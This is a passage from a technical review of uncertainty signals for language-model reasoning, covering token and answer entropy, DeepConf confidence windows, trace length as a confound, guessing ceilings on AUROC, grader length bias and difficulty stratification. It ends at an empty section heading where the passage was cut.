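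The mean also does not depend on where the uncertain tokens are. The 20 one-bit tokens in the shorter trace could be spread evenly or all fall within one passage of 100 tokens. The whole-trace mean is 0.04 bits in both cases, but in the second case that passage's mean is 0.22 bits.

### Words, digits and word endings

The mean also depends on the kind of text in the trace. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tokens of 660,480 traces by the characters each token contained. Mean entropy was 0.535 nats for words, 0.238 for punctuation and formatting, 0.163 for mathematical symbols and 0.047 for digits. Words had the highest entropy in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because a sentence can continue in many ways, while the preceding calculation mostly determines the digits of a result.

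A trace's mean entropy depends partly on its mix of tokens. If every word has an entropy of 0.535 nats and every digit 0.047, a trace that is half words and half digits has a mean of 0.29 nats, while one that is 80% words and 20% digits has a mean of 0.44. The second mean is 50% higher even though the model was equally certain about each type of token in both traces. A threshold set on arithmetic problems may therefore be quite wrong for questions that need a prose explanation.

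Long or rare words that take several tokens also lower a trace's average entropy. In two-token words, the first token had a mean entropy of 0.447 nats and the second only 0.050, because the first token leaves few ways to finish the word.

The mix of token types distorts the signal, and Zhou and colleagues tried to correct for this by averaging each type separately and giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight. They applied the correction to the gap between the log-probabilities of the first and twentieth most likely tokens, a score that performs much like token confidence. Within-problem AUROC rose for four of the five models, but by at most 0.023, so the signal remained weak. Leaving out selected tokens gave no consistent improvement.

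### The last stretch and the worst stretch

Fu and colleagues argue that a trace can fail at one point even when token confidence is high in most of it. DeepConf therefore averages token confidence over parts of the trace. One of these averages, tail confidence, covers a fixed number of final tokens (2,048 in their experiments).

Another is the lowest sliding-window average, which they call lowest group confidence. An evaluator computes it in three steps. The first is to calculate the token confidence C at every position. The second is to average it over a window of the n most recent tokens:

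W(i) = (1/n) × [C(i − n + 1) + … + C(i)]

The last is to take the lowest of these averages:

C_least = minimum of W(i) over all positions i

Fu and colleagues set n to 2,048 in their experiments with this score. They also tested a less extreme version, the mean of the lowest 10% of windows.

Software can track the lowest window while the model is still writing. DeepConf generates 16 complete traces for a question, sets a threshold from their scores, and stops any later trace as soon as its current window falls below the threshold. But a 2,048-token window can cover nearly all of a short trace. The grade-school traces in Mallappa's test averaged 2,081 tokens, and at that length the lowest full window is almost the same as the whole-trace mean.

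Zhou and colleagues' data also support focusing on the end of the trace. Short windows at the start were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same problem, and windows of the same length at the end did better. Even so, the tokens of the final answer alone reached an average AUROC of only 0.633. For ranking problems by how often the model solved them, however, about 1,000 tokens from the start of the trace worked almost as well as longer stretches.

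Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, asked whether any fixed average captures all the information in the token scores. They sampled 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions per benchmark from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and trained a small neural network to predict whether a trace was correct from only its last 2,048 token confidences. On all three benchmarks, the network had a higher AUROC than tail confidence at every input length they tried, and also beat the lowest-10% score. So the order of the values contains information that the averages lose. However, training the network required traces graded for correctness from 600 questions per benchmark, while DeepConf's averages require no graded traces.

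### The shape of the curve

Instead of averaging, an evaluator can describe how uncertainty changes over the trace. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, did this with what they call an uncertainty trace profile. At every token they computed three measures:

- the entropy of the next token
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose
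- the squared size of the gradient of p, which shows how much small changes in the model's parameters would change p

They then computed the same measures for the model's final answer, which gave six curves per trace. For each curve they recorded the average over the early, middle and late parts, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fitted. A logistic regression used these 30 features to predict whether the answer was right.

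The experiments used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and ProntoQA (small logic puzzles). The table compares the AUROC of the profiles with that of self-certainty, a whole-trace average closely related to mean token confidence.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
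| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profiles did well on GSM8K, but on the logic puzzles they were near chance for two of the five models. The comparison with self-certainty also favours the profiles, because Grünefeld and colleagues trained the regression on graded answers from the same benchmark, while self-certainty involves no training. They generated only one trace per problem, always taking the most likely token, so the AUROC is pooled across problems and may largely reflect which problems were easy.

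They also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens on GSM8K, and conclude that errors can be detected early. But this figure presumably comes from Qwen 2.5, the only model above 0.79 on full traces, and 300 tokens may cover most of its solution. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured an average solution length of 235 tokens for a larger Qwen 2.5 model on the same benchmark.

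It is also unclear how the shape of the decline in uncertainty relates to correctness. The abstract associates a steeper, less linear decline with correct traces, while the discussion section associates a steeper, more linear one with incorrect traces. The detailed results mostly support the abstract on steepness, but the results on linearity vary by model. Correct traces were more linear than incorrect ones in Llama 3.1 and less linear in the reasoning models.

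Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, used how entropy varied over a trace to choose among answers to the same problem, which avoids mixing easy and hard problems. They split each trace into steps at blank lines, averaged token entropy within each step, and rescaled these averages to run from 0 to 1. They counted sharp jumps between neighbouring steps (changes more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change) and measured the variance across all steps. They sampled five traces per question from three models on four mathematics benchmarks, and repeated this with three seeds.

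Picking the trace with the fewest jumps worked best. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, it was right about 43% of the time. Picking the highest variance gave 41%, and picking the highest self-certainty gave 40%. Picking the lowest mean entropy gave 39%, slightly below the 40% expected from a random pick. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that mean entropy is close to chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect traces for the same problem.

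These gains are small, and three of the benchmarks are competitions with about 30 questions each. A trace with more steps has more chances to contain a jump, so the rule tends to favour shorter traces. The high-variance rule is harder to interpret than it seems, because one extreme spike squeezes the other rescaled values together and lowers the variance. Both rules may therefore reject some of the same spiky traces.

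Gwak and colleagues also noticed that words such as "but", "alternatively" and "wait" sometimes appear more often in correct traces. But Fu and colleagues treat runs of low-confidence words like "wait" and "however" as signs that the reasoning is breaking down. A model may write "wait" when it catches an error or when it abandons a sound approach, so both patterns can occur.

### Entropy over answers

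An evaluator can apply the same entropy formula to final answers. If six of eight sampled traces give one answer and two give another, the answer entropy is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or 0.81 bits. Computing answer entropy in this example takes eight complete traces, while computing token entropy takes one.

Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy because they miss rare answers. The standard Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1) / (2m) nats, where K is the number of different answers seen and m is the number of samples. In the example, it raises the estimate from 0.81 to 0.90 bits.

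Zhao measured how answer entropy changes over the course of a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems, with about five steps per solution. After every step, Zhao sampled five continuations from the model and computed the entropy of their answers. Zhao then checked whether this entropy ever rose from one step to the next.

Entropy never rose from one step to the next in 221 of the 300 solutions, and 68.8% of those were right, compared with 46.8% of the rest. A system that answered only those 221 problems would cover 73.7% of the set and be 5.8 percentage points more accurate than one that answered everything. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict whether a solution was right (rank correlation −0.06).

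Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy curve matters and the size of the drop doesn't. Part of this may have a simpler explanation. A solution passes the rule if entropy never rises, so it passes when all five answers agree from start to finish, as they often will on an easy problem. The total drop is then zero, but it is also zero when the answers stay equally scattered throughout, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

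The number of rises was more informative than the yes-or-no rule. On MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems, accuracy was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, accuracy fell from 93.2% with no rises to 63.9% with three or more. These GSM8K figures imply an overall accuracy of about 90%, but the same model scored 63% on the 300 problems from this set. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the setup must have differed between the two runs. On the full set, answering only the problems with no rises improves accuracy by about 3.7 points instead of 5.8.

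The method also took about 1,500 tokens per problem, while sampling three complete solutions took 831. Ranking problems by how well those three solutions agreed gave higher accuracy at the same coverage, 70.6%. Part of that gain in accuracy comes from the majority vote, which corrects some answers as well as ranking them.

### When falling entropy means progress

Answer entropy is computed only from the model's own probabilities, so it can fall when the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer and a wrong one each have a probability of 50% before a reasoning step, and afterward the wrong one has 90% and the right one 10%. Answer entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, as it would if the right answer had risen to 90%.

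Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, define the condition under which falling entropy does indicate progress. For each step k, they compare the right answer's probability before and after:

Δ(k) = log [p(right answer after step k) / p(right answer before step k)]

The stepwise informativeness assumption is that Δ is positive on average across all steps that lower answer entropy, though it may be negative for individual steps.

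The logarithm makes the assumption stronger than it seems. In the example, a step towards the right answer gives a Δ of +0.85 in base-2 logarithms, and a step towards the wrong one gives −2.32. If every step had one of these two values, more than 73% of the steps would have to go towards the right answer for the average to be positive. A model with well-calibrated answer probabilities would meet this condition, because the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability would be right 90% of the time.

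Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that whether the assumption holds depends on how the model was trained. Training on raw text rewards predictable continuations, whether or not they lead to a correct answer. Fine-tuning on worked solutions with correct answers connects the reasoning to the right answer, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers should strengthen the connection.

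Testing the assumption directly would have taken too much computation, so they used a substitute. For 16 models and four benchmarks, they sampled one trace per question and paused it at regular intervals. At each pause they sampled 16 continuations and estimated the answer entropy and the surprisal of the right answer (the negative logarithm of its probability). They computed the correlation between the two along each trace. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to gain probability as entropy falls. Even this substitute took on the order of 1,000 hours on data-centre graphics processors.

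The table gives the average correlation for the six models tested both before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. MATH here means competition-level algebra problems.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
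| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Tuning raised the correlation in every pair, and on MATH it was clearly strong only in the larger tuned models. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also fine-tuned the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked GSM8K solutions and measured the correlation during training. It started negative, rose steadily and stayed positive. Shuffling the tokens of the partial traces reduced the correlation to about zero in the four models they checked, so the effect depends on the content of the reasoning and not just its length.

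These results may have a less interesting explanation. When the model is choosing between only two answers, any fall in entropy makes the leading answer more probable and the other less probable. The correlation would then be positive simply because the model favours the right answer, and fine-tuning may raise it mainly by making the model more accurate. If so, falling answer entropy is most trustworthy on problems the model usually solves, where an evaluator has the least need for it.

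The setup may also explain why a distilled DeepSeek R1 model had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH. The experiment limited generation to 600 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, and counted every output without a readable answer as the same "no answer". If most continuations reached the limit before giving an answer, both the entropy and the probability of the right answer would have been low, which alone would produce a negative correlation.

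### What access each score needs

Agreement and answer entropy require only the text of the answers. Zhao's curve also requires a way to make the model continue from a partial trace. Token confidence requires the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each step, and exact entropy requires the whole distribution. Grünefeld and colleagues' gradient measure requires the model's parameters, although their regressions on entropy alone reached an AUROC of up to 0.78.

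Entropy computed from only the top 20 tokens is too low. Suppose 1,000 other tokens equally share the remaining 1% of the probability. The calculation then omits 0.01 × log₂ 100,000, or 0.17 bits, which is four times the whole-trace mean in the earlier example. Comparisons between traces are safe only if all the scores use the same cut-off.

Commercial services offer little log-probability data for reasoning traces. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page states that support for parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

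Posts on OpenAI's developer forum are more specific. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which users can expect from the GPT-5 series. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities for the visible answer if the user turns reasoning off and doesn't require output in a fixed data format.

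A developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Gemini's older interface provides log-probabilities through Google's cloud platform, but that the newer interface's settings leave them out.

The forum posts describe particular versions, and support can change with each release, so an evaluator should send a test request before planning a study. The evaluator should also check which tokens the returned values cover, since log-probabilities for a short visible answer do not measure the entropy of the reasoning before it. A model with downloadable weights is the dependable option for a full trace, and all the trace experiments in this section used one.

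## Ruling out length, guessing and grading artefacts

Models tend to write longer reasoning traces when they get the answer wrong. Any score that changes with length will therefore separate right from wrong answers to some extent, even if it doesn't measure uncertainty. Lucky guesses can make a good signal look weak, and grading mistakes can raise or lower the AUROC. An evaluator should check all three before attributing an AUROC to stated confidence or entropy.

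### Trace length as a signal

Ranking answers from shortest trace to longest requires no token probabilities or changes to the prompt. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested this on four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, using ten datasets, most of them multiple-choice. Length had an average AUROC of 0.685 to 0.738, depending on the model. Stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 0.724 to 0.760 and was higher than length for three of the four models. Rescaling the two signals to the same spread and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, so each contains some information the other lacks.

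For the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, length reached only 0.598. Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes length a useful signal, and they checked two other explanations. One is that hard questions need longer answers. On 10,000 mathematics questions sorted by difficulty, length still predicted correctness better than chance within each difficulty level, although questions at the same level can differ a good deal in difficulty.

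The other explanation is that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which may teach a model to make its wrong answers longer. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. Both gains are small, but the division evidently isn't needed to produce them.

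Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that reasoning training is necessary. The study counts eight open models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B account for four of them because each was run with its reasoning mode on and off, which changes the reasoning but not the parameters. The others are two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Each model answered every problem eight times on five benchmarks: MATH-500, two sets of competition problems (AIME and AMC), the four-option GPQA-Diamond and the ten-option MMLU-Pro. All 74,944 samples were generated with one seed.

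On MATH-500, the AUROC of length was between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models, and Gemma-3-27B had the highest value. The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning models would show a stronger link between length and correctness, and counts that prediction as failed.

The answer format made a much bigger difference. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Most of the results of Devic and colleagues fall within the multiple-choice range. Althoubi argues that length is informative when it varies widely with task difficulty, as it does in competition mathematics, and that it could not vary much in most of the earlier datasets.

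Format can't be the whole explanation, because Devic and colleagues found a difference between ordinary and reasoning models on the same questions. But the two results are compatible if variation in length is what matters. An ordinary model answers most multiple-choice questions briefly, and reasoning training allows its answers to vary more in length. Even an ordinary model writes long solutions to hard problems in competition mathematics. Evaluators should therefore compute the length baseline for every model and benchmark, including models with no reasoning mode.

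### DeepConf against length

Mallappa compared trace length with DeepConf's lowest group confidence (the lowest average confidence over any 2,048-token window) on 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Mallappa computed within-problem AUROC and left out traces that hit the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer, since any length-related score would flag those easily.

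To find out what the score adds beyond trace length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of length. Mallappa then fitted a single slope across all problems to predict the score from the length, and defined the corrected score as the actual score minus the predicted one. For example, if the slope implies that confidence falls by 0.5 whenever length doubles, a trace twice as long as is typical for its problem should score 0.5 below the problem's average. If it scores only 0.3 below, its corrected score is +0.2, meaning that its confidence is higher than its length predicts.

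| Within-problem AUROC | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length was clearly better on MATH-500 (a lead of 0.130, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.257) and about equal on GSM8K. With length removed, neither DeepConf's score nor mean confidence over the whole trace was better than chance on either benchmark.

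The lowest window tends to be lower in a longer trace for a statistical reason, just as the coldest week of a year is usually much colder than the coldest week of a single month. The year includes winter, and averaging over a week smooths out daily changes but leaves the seasons. Shuffling the days of the year at random would make the coldest week only slightly colder than the rest.

Most of the variation in token confidence consists of slow drifts over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Averaging over a window of 2,048 tokens leaves these drifts in place, so a longer trace has more chances to contain a window with low average confidence. If each token's confidence varied independently, averaging would shrink the variation by a factor of about 45 (the square root of 2,048), and the lowest window average would hardly depend on the length of the trace.

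Mallappa tested this within single traces of at least 6,144 tokens, so differences between right and wrong traces can't explain the result. As Mallappa extended the portion examined from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which keeps every value but destroys the drift, it fell by only 0.15. Mallappa also kept the strength of the slow and fast fluctuations but randomised their timing, and the falls were 1.10 and 0.75, larger than in the real traces. Ordinary drift is therefore enough to lower the score of a long trace, even if nothing has gone wrong in the reasoning.

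On MATH-500, most of the correlation between confidence and trace length comes from taking the minimum over windows. Among correct traces, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the lowest window's confidence and −0.08 for mean confidence. On GSM8K, where three quarters of the answered traces were shorter than one window, the two scores were mostly the same.

Shorter windows helped only on MATH-500, where an average that gave most weight to the last 256 or so tokens raised AUROC from 0.585 to 0.684, still below the AUROC of length alone. On GSM8K, no window beat DeepConf's. A measure of rapid fluctuation from token to token kept some information after length was removed, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks, but combining it with length did no better than length alone.

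None of the scores reliably improved the final answers. Mallappa kept between 6% and 75% of each problem's traces, chosen by score, and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 89.0% to 92.0% on MATH-500 and 87.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% and 91.0% for a vote among all answered traces. (Stopping weak traces early was no better than sampling fewer traces.) MATH-500 left almost no room for improvement, because at least one of the 16 traces was right for 92.5% of the problems, and a perfect selector could have gained only one problem in 200. GSM8K left seven points of room, so the lack of a consistent gain there is more informative.

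The study's most important results, the MATH-500 AUROCs, also rest on only 31 problems. Of the 3,200 MATH-500 traces, 21.4% counted as wrong, but 17.7% had hit the token limit, so at most about 120 ended in a wrong answer. The 95% interval for the length-removed score is 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest real signal is still possible. The GSM8K interval is tighter, at 0.463 to 0.575. Mallappa used one small model at one temperature, while Fu and colleagues report DeepConf's gains for much larger models on harder competition problems, where the effect of length may differ.

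### Other ways to remove length

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for DeepConf with larger models. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with three seeds. They sorted the responses to each dataset into ten equal groups by token count, computed AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. This method needs no assumption about how the score changes with length.

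The AUROC of length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, so the grouping removed most of length's effect. DeepConf lost only 0.018 from an initial 0.678, and mean token entropy lost 0.015 from 0.673. Some methods that need more compute did worse. TokUR, which runs the model five times with small changes to its parameters, started with a higher AUROC than DeepConf or mean token entropy but lost 0.094.

The two studies' findings are compatible because Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while Mallappa compared answers to the same problem. Across different questions, a score can still benefit from reflecting difficulty. Token confidence may therefore provide information beyond length when a system flags doubtful answers, but none when it chooses among samples for one problem. Model size could also account for some of the difference, since neither study made both comparisons.

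Althoubi used a third method, replacing scores and lengths with their ranks before fitting the relationship between them. This suits reasoning traces, where a score may fall steadily with length but not along a straight line. Whichever method an evaluator chooses, applying it first to length itself is a useful check. The AUROC should be at or near 0.5, and if it isn't, the method has left some of the length effect in place.

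Subtracting the confidence predicted from trace length can go badly wrong when many scores are tied. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence in most of its answers, and its confidence tends to fall slightly as traces get longer. The prediction is then lower for long traces, so 95% on a long trace gets a higher corrected score than 95% on a short one. The correction therefore ranks the tied answers with the longest traces as most confident, even though answers with longer traces are more often wrong.

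This may explain an odd result in Althoubi's data. Ranking Gemma-3-12B's answers by how few hedging words they contained gave an AUROC of 0.467, which fell to 0.148 after length was removed. Ranking this model's MATH-500 answers shortest-first gave an AUROC of 0.893, so longest-first would give 0.107, close to 0.148. Stated confidence has the same weakness because models use so few distinct values. Grouping answers by length is safer for this signal, since tied answers stay tied.

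A score can be useful even if its AUROC is low after removing length. If a difficult step makes the next tokens less predictable and also leads to more writing, length and entropy both reflect that difficulty, and removing length discards part of the signal. The corrected AUROC measures what the score adds for someone who already knows the length, which is usually the practical question because tokens are easy to count.

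Length also affects scores that seem unrelated to it. Devic and colleagues counted how often a trace used any of the 50 tokens at which the model's entropy is highest on average, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". For one model, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length, and they suggest that such tokens are a main reason why length predicts correctness. But longer traces have room for more of these tokens, and the rank correlation between the count and length was typically above 0.8.

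In Althoubi's test of Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a count of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 with length removed. Hedging words per token had an AUROC of 0.611, somewhat better than chance. Mallappa also found a small difference on MATH-500, with 6.7 words such as "wait" per thousand tokens in wrong traces and 5.8 in right ones. So the frequency of these words may contain a little information of its own, but the raw count mostly measures length.

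### The ceiling set by guessing

On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are lucky guesses. A signal computed from the model's output can't separate these from unlucky guesses, because the model was equally uncertain in both cases. This limits the AUROC any signal can reach. Althoubi calculates the limit for a simple case, in which a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random.

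Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of a correct guess, which is 0.25 with four options. If the model knows a share K of the answers, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, and therefore

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The best possible signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one. Lucky guesses rank above wrong answers only half of the time. Weighting the two kinds of right answer by how common they are gives

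ceiling = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 0.386, so K is 0.136 / 0.75, or 0.181. Out of 1,000 questions, it would know 181 answers and guess the other 819, getting about 205 of them right. More than half of its 386 right answers would be lucky guesses. The AUROC ceiling is therefore (181 + 205/2) / 386, or about 0.735. Agreement among the model's eight samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which is about 45% of the way from chance to that ceiling, though it looks close to useless when compared with a maximum of 1.

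The ceiling is lowest when accuracy is poor and the options are few:

| Accuracy | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.963 |
| 80% | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.986 |
| 90% | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.994 |

An AUROC of 0.65 would be close to the ceiling for a model that is right on 60% of true-or-false questions, but mediocre on a ten-option test at the same accuracy. The ceiling doesn't explain every difference, though, because agreement was a weaker signal for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU-Pro even after allowing for lucky guesses. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, agreement had an AUROC of 0.867 against a ceiling of 0.980, which is 76% of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

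All 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark stayed at least 0.094 below their ceilings. Althoubi points out that partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options, only lowers the true limit. But misleading questions raise it. If Gemma-3-12B always chose the same wrong option on 200 of the 1,000 questions, it would have to know 248 answers and guess 138 correctly to reach the same accuracy, and the ceiling would be at least 0.82. Such questions certainly exist, so the formula gives only a rough limit.

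Guessing is an even bigger problem for within-problem AUROC, which uses only the questions a model answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. If the model always either knows the answer or guesses, it is guessing on all of these questions, and no signal can score above 0.5 on them. A poor within-problem result on multiple choice is therefore weak evidence against a signal unless the signal also does poorly on open-ended questions.

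### Graders that penalise long answers

AUROC also depends on how answers are graded. Many studies of free-text answers have used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The usual version, F1, balances the share of the reference that appears in the answer against the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With the common pass mark of 0.5, this correct answer is graded as wrong.

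Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show when grading mistakes matter. If the mistakes are unrelated to the signal, they shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion. Suppose 90% of the answers marked right are right, and 90% of those marked wrong are wrong. A true AUROC of 0.80 then appears as 0.74 and a true 0.70 as 0.66, so both are too low but the better signal still scores higher.

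Grading mistakes can change which signal ranks higher when they depend on something that also affects one of the signals. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Another signal, unrelated to length, has a true AUROC of 0.70. Now suppose the grader wrongly fails 40 of the 50 long right answers. Short answers now pass more often, which raises the AUROC of length to 0.74. The other signal's AUROC falls to 0.64, so a study using this grader would wrongly recommend length.

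Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They tested eight signals with seven graders, using four models and four sets of short factual questions. Answer length was competitive with the other signals when graders relied on shared words or text similarity, but came last when a language model compared each answer with the reference. Human annotators rated 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them best. The best judges' scores also hardly depended on answer length.

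A version of ROUGE-L that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer avoids the length problem, but a response that lists several possible answers can score well on it. Santilli and colleagues warn that a language-model judge's errors may correlate with the signal if the same model produces both the grades and the signal, and that writing style could influence both the judge and stated confidence. Devic and colleagues used Qwen2.5 to judge answers from models built on Qwen2.5, so it would be useful for people to check some of those grades.

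If the grader of a reasoning model sees only the answer, the length of the trace affects grading less than the length of the answer. Exact matching of a number or an option letter, which Althoubi used, has no direct length bias. But a response without a readable answer usually counts as wrong, and these responses tend to be long. On AIME, 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses in reasoning mode had no readable answer, mostly because they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. They made up 28% of its errors, and any score that falls with length would detect them easily.

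The same thing can happen without a token limit. On GPQA-Diamond, 7% of Gemma-3-12B's responses gave an answer that wasn't one of the options, typically a calculated value. Counting them as wrong lowers its accuracy from 38.6% to 35.9%. On MMLU-Pro, such responses were also clearly longer than the rest, which makes length look better at detecting errors than it is. An evaluator should report the share of unreadable and cut-off responses for each benchmark and compute AUROC with and without them. If the signal is good only when they are included, a simple check for a missing answer would work just as well.

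## Testing the signals across levels of difficulty

Hard problems lead to longer traces, more guessing and more unreadable answers, so the artefacts described above are partly effects of difficulty. Difficulty also affects the signals directly. An evaluator who computes only a single AUROC or ECE for a whole benchmark can't tell whether a signal detects wrong answers or only hard questions. Sorting the questions by difficulty helps, but the result depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty.

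### Four measures of difficulty

The most familiar measure of difficulty is a human rating. HARP, a collection of problems from US mathematics competitions, has six levels of difficulty, and the MATH benchmark has five. These ratings exist before any model runs, so they can't depend on the signal under test. But they only partly match how often models fail. Bao and colleagues compared human ratings with the share of eight models that failed on each problem, and found a rank correlation of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC, another set of competition problems.

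An evaluator can also use that failure rate as the measure of difficulty. The evaluator has to leave out the tested model, because otherwise its own mistakes would raise the difficulty score and create a link between difficulty and its errors. The measure also depends on which other models the evaluator picks. Bao and colleagues divided their eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the two difficulty rankings each time. The median correlation was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. This noise lowers the correlation between difficulty and any signal, so a weak correlation on HARP may be partly due to the difficulty measure. A question with a mistake in its answer key will also look extremely hard, since every competent model fails on it.

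A third measure of difficulty is the tested model's own success rate. *REWIND* (2026), for example, groups MATH-500 questions by how many of 20 attempts the model got right. This is the most relevant measure for predicting what that model will do, but it needs many samples. If the model solves a problem half the time, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

Finally, a few tasks have a known maximum accuracy. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, nobody can predict its flips with better than 70% accuracy, so the difficulty of that task is 0.30 for any model. This measure has no sampling noise, but we can use it only when we know the true probabilities.

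### Sorting and scoring with the same samples

Measuring a problem's difficulty by the model's own success rate is risky if the evaluator computes that rate from the same answers used to score the signal. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models that reason about text and images, classifies a problem as easy if at least six of eight attempts succeed and hard if at most two do. It uses these groups to adjust training rewards, where reusing the answers does little harm, but the same rule would mislead an evaluator who scored a signal on those same attempts.

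Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems and always states 50% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the problems are equally hard. In eight attempts at each problem, about 145 problems will look easy by luck alone, with six or more successes, and another 145 will look hard, with two or fewer. On those attempts, the model is right 22% of the time in the "hard" group, where it seems overconfident, and 78% of the time in the "easy" group, where it seems underconfident, a gap of 28 points in each case. The simplest fix is to draw 16 samples per problem, sort the problems by eight of them, and score the signal on the other eight. Accuracy is then about 50% in every group, matching the stated confidence.

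Something similar may have happened in one of Bao and colleagues' analyses. They sorted problems into four difficulty bands to see where GPT-5.4 improves on two smaller models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B. On both E2H-AMC and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the smaller models' average accuracy was exactly 0% in the hardest band and 100% in the easiest, which suggests that the smaller models' own answers determined the bands. GPT-5.4 scored 6.3 points lower than the smaller models on the easiest E2H-AMC problems, but no model could have scored above their 100%, so this is weak evidence that sending easy problems to a stronger model does harm.

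### Confidence that moves less than accuracy

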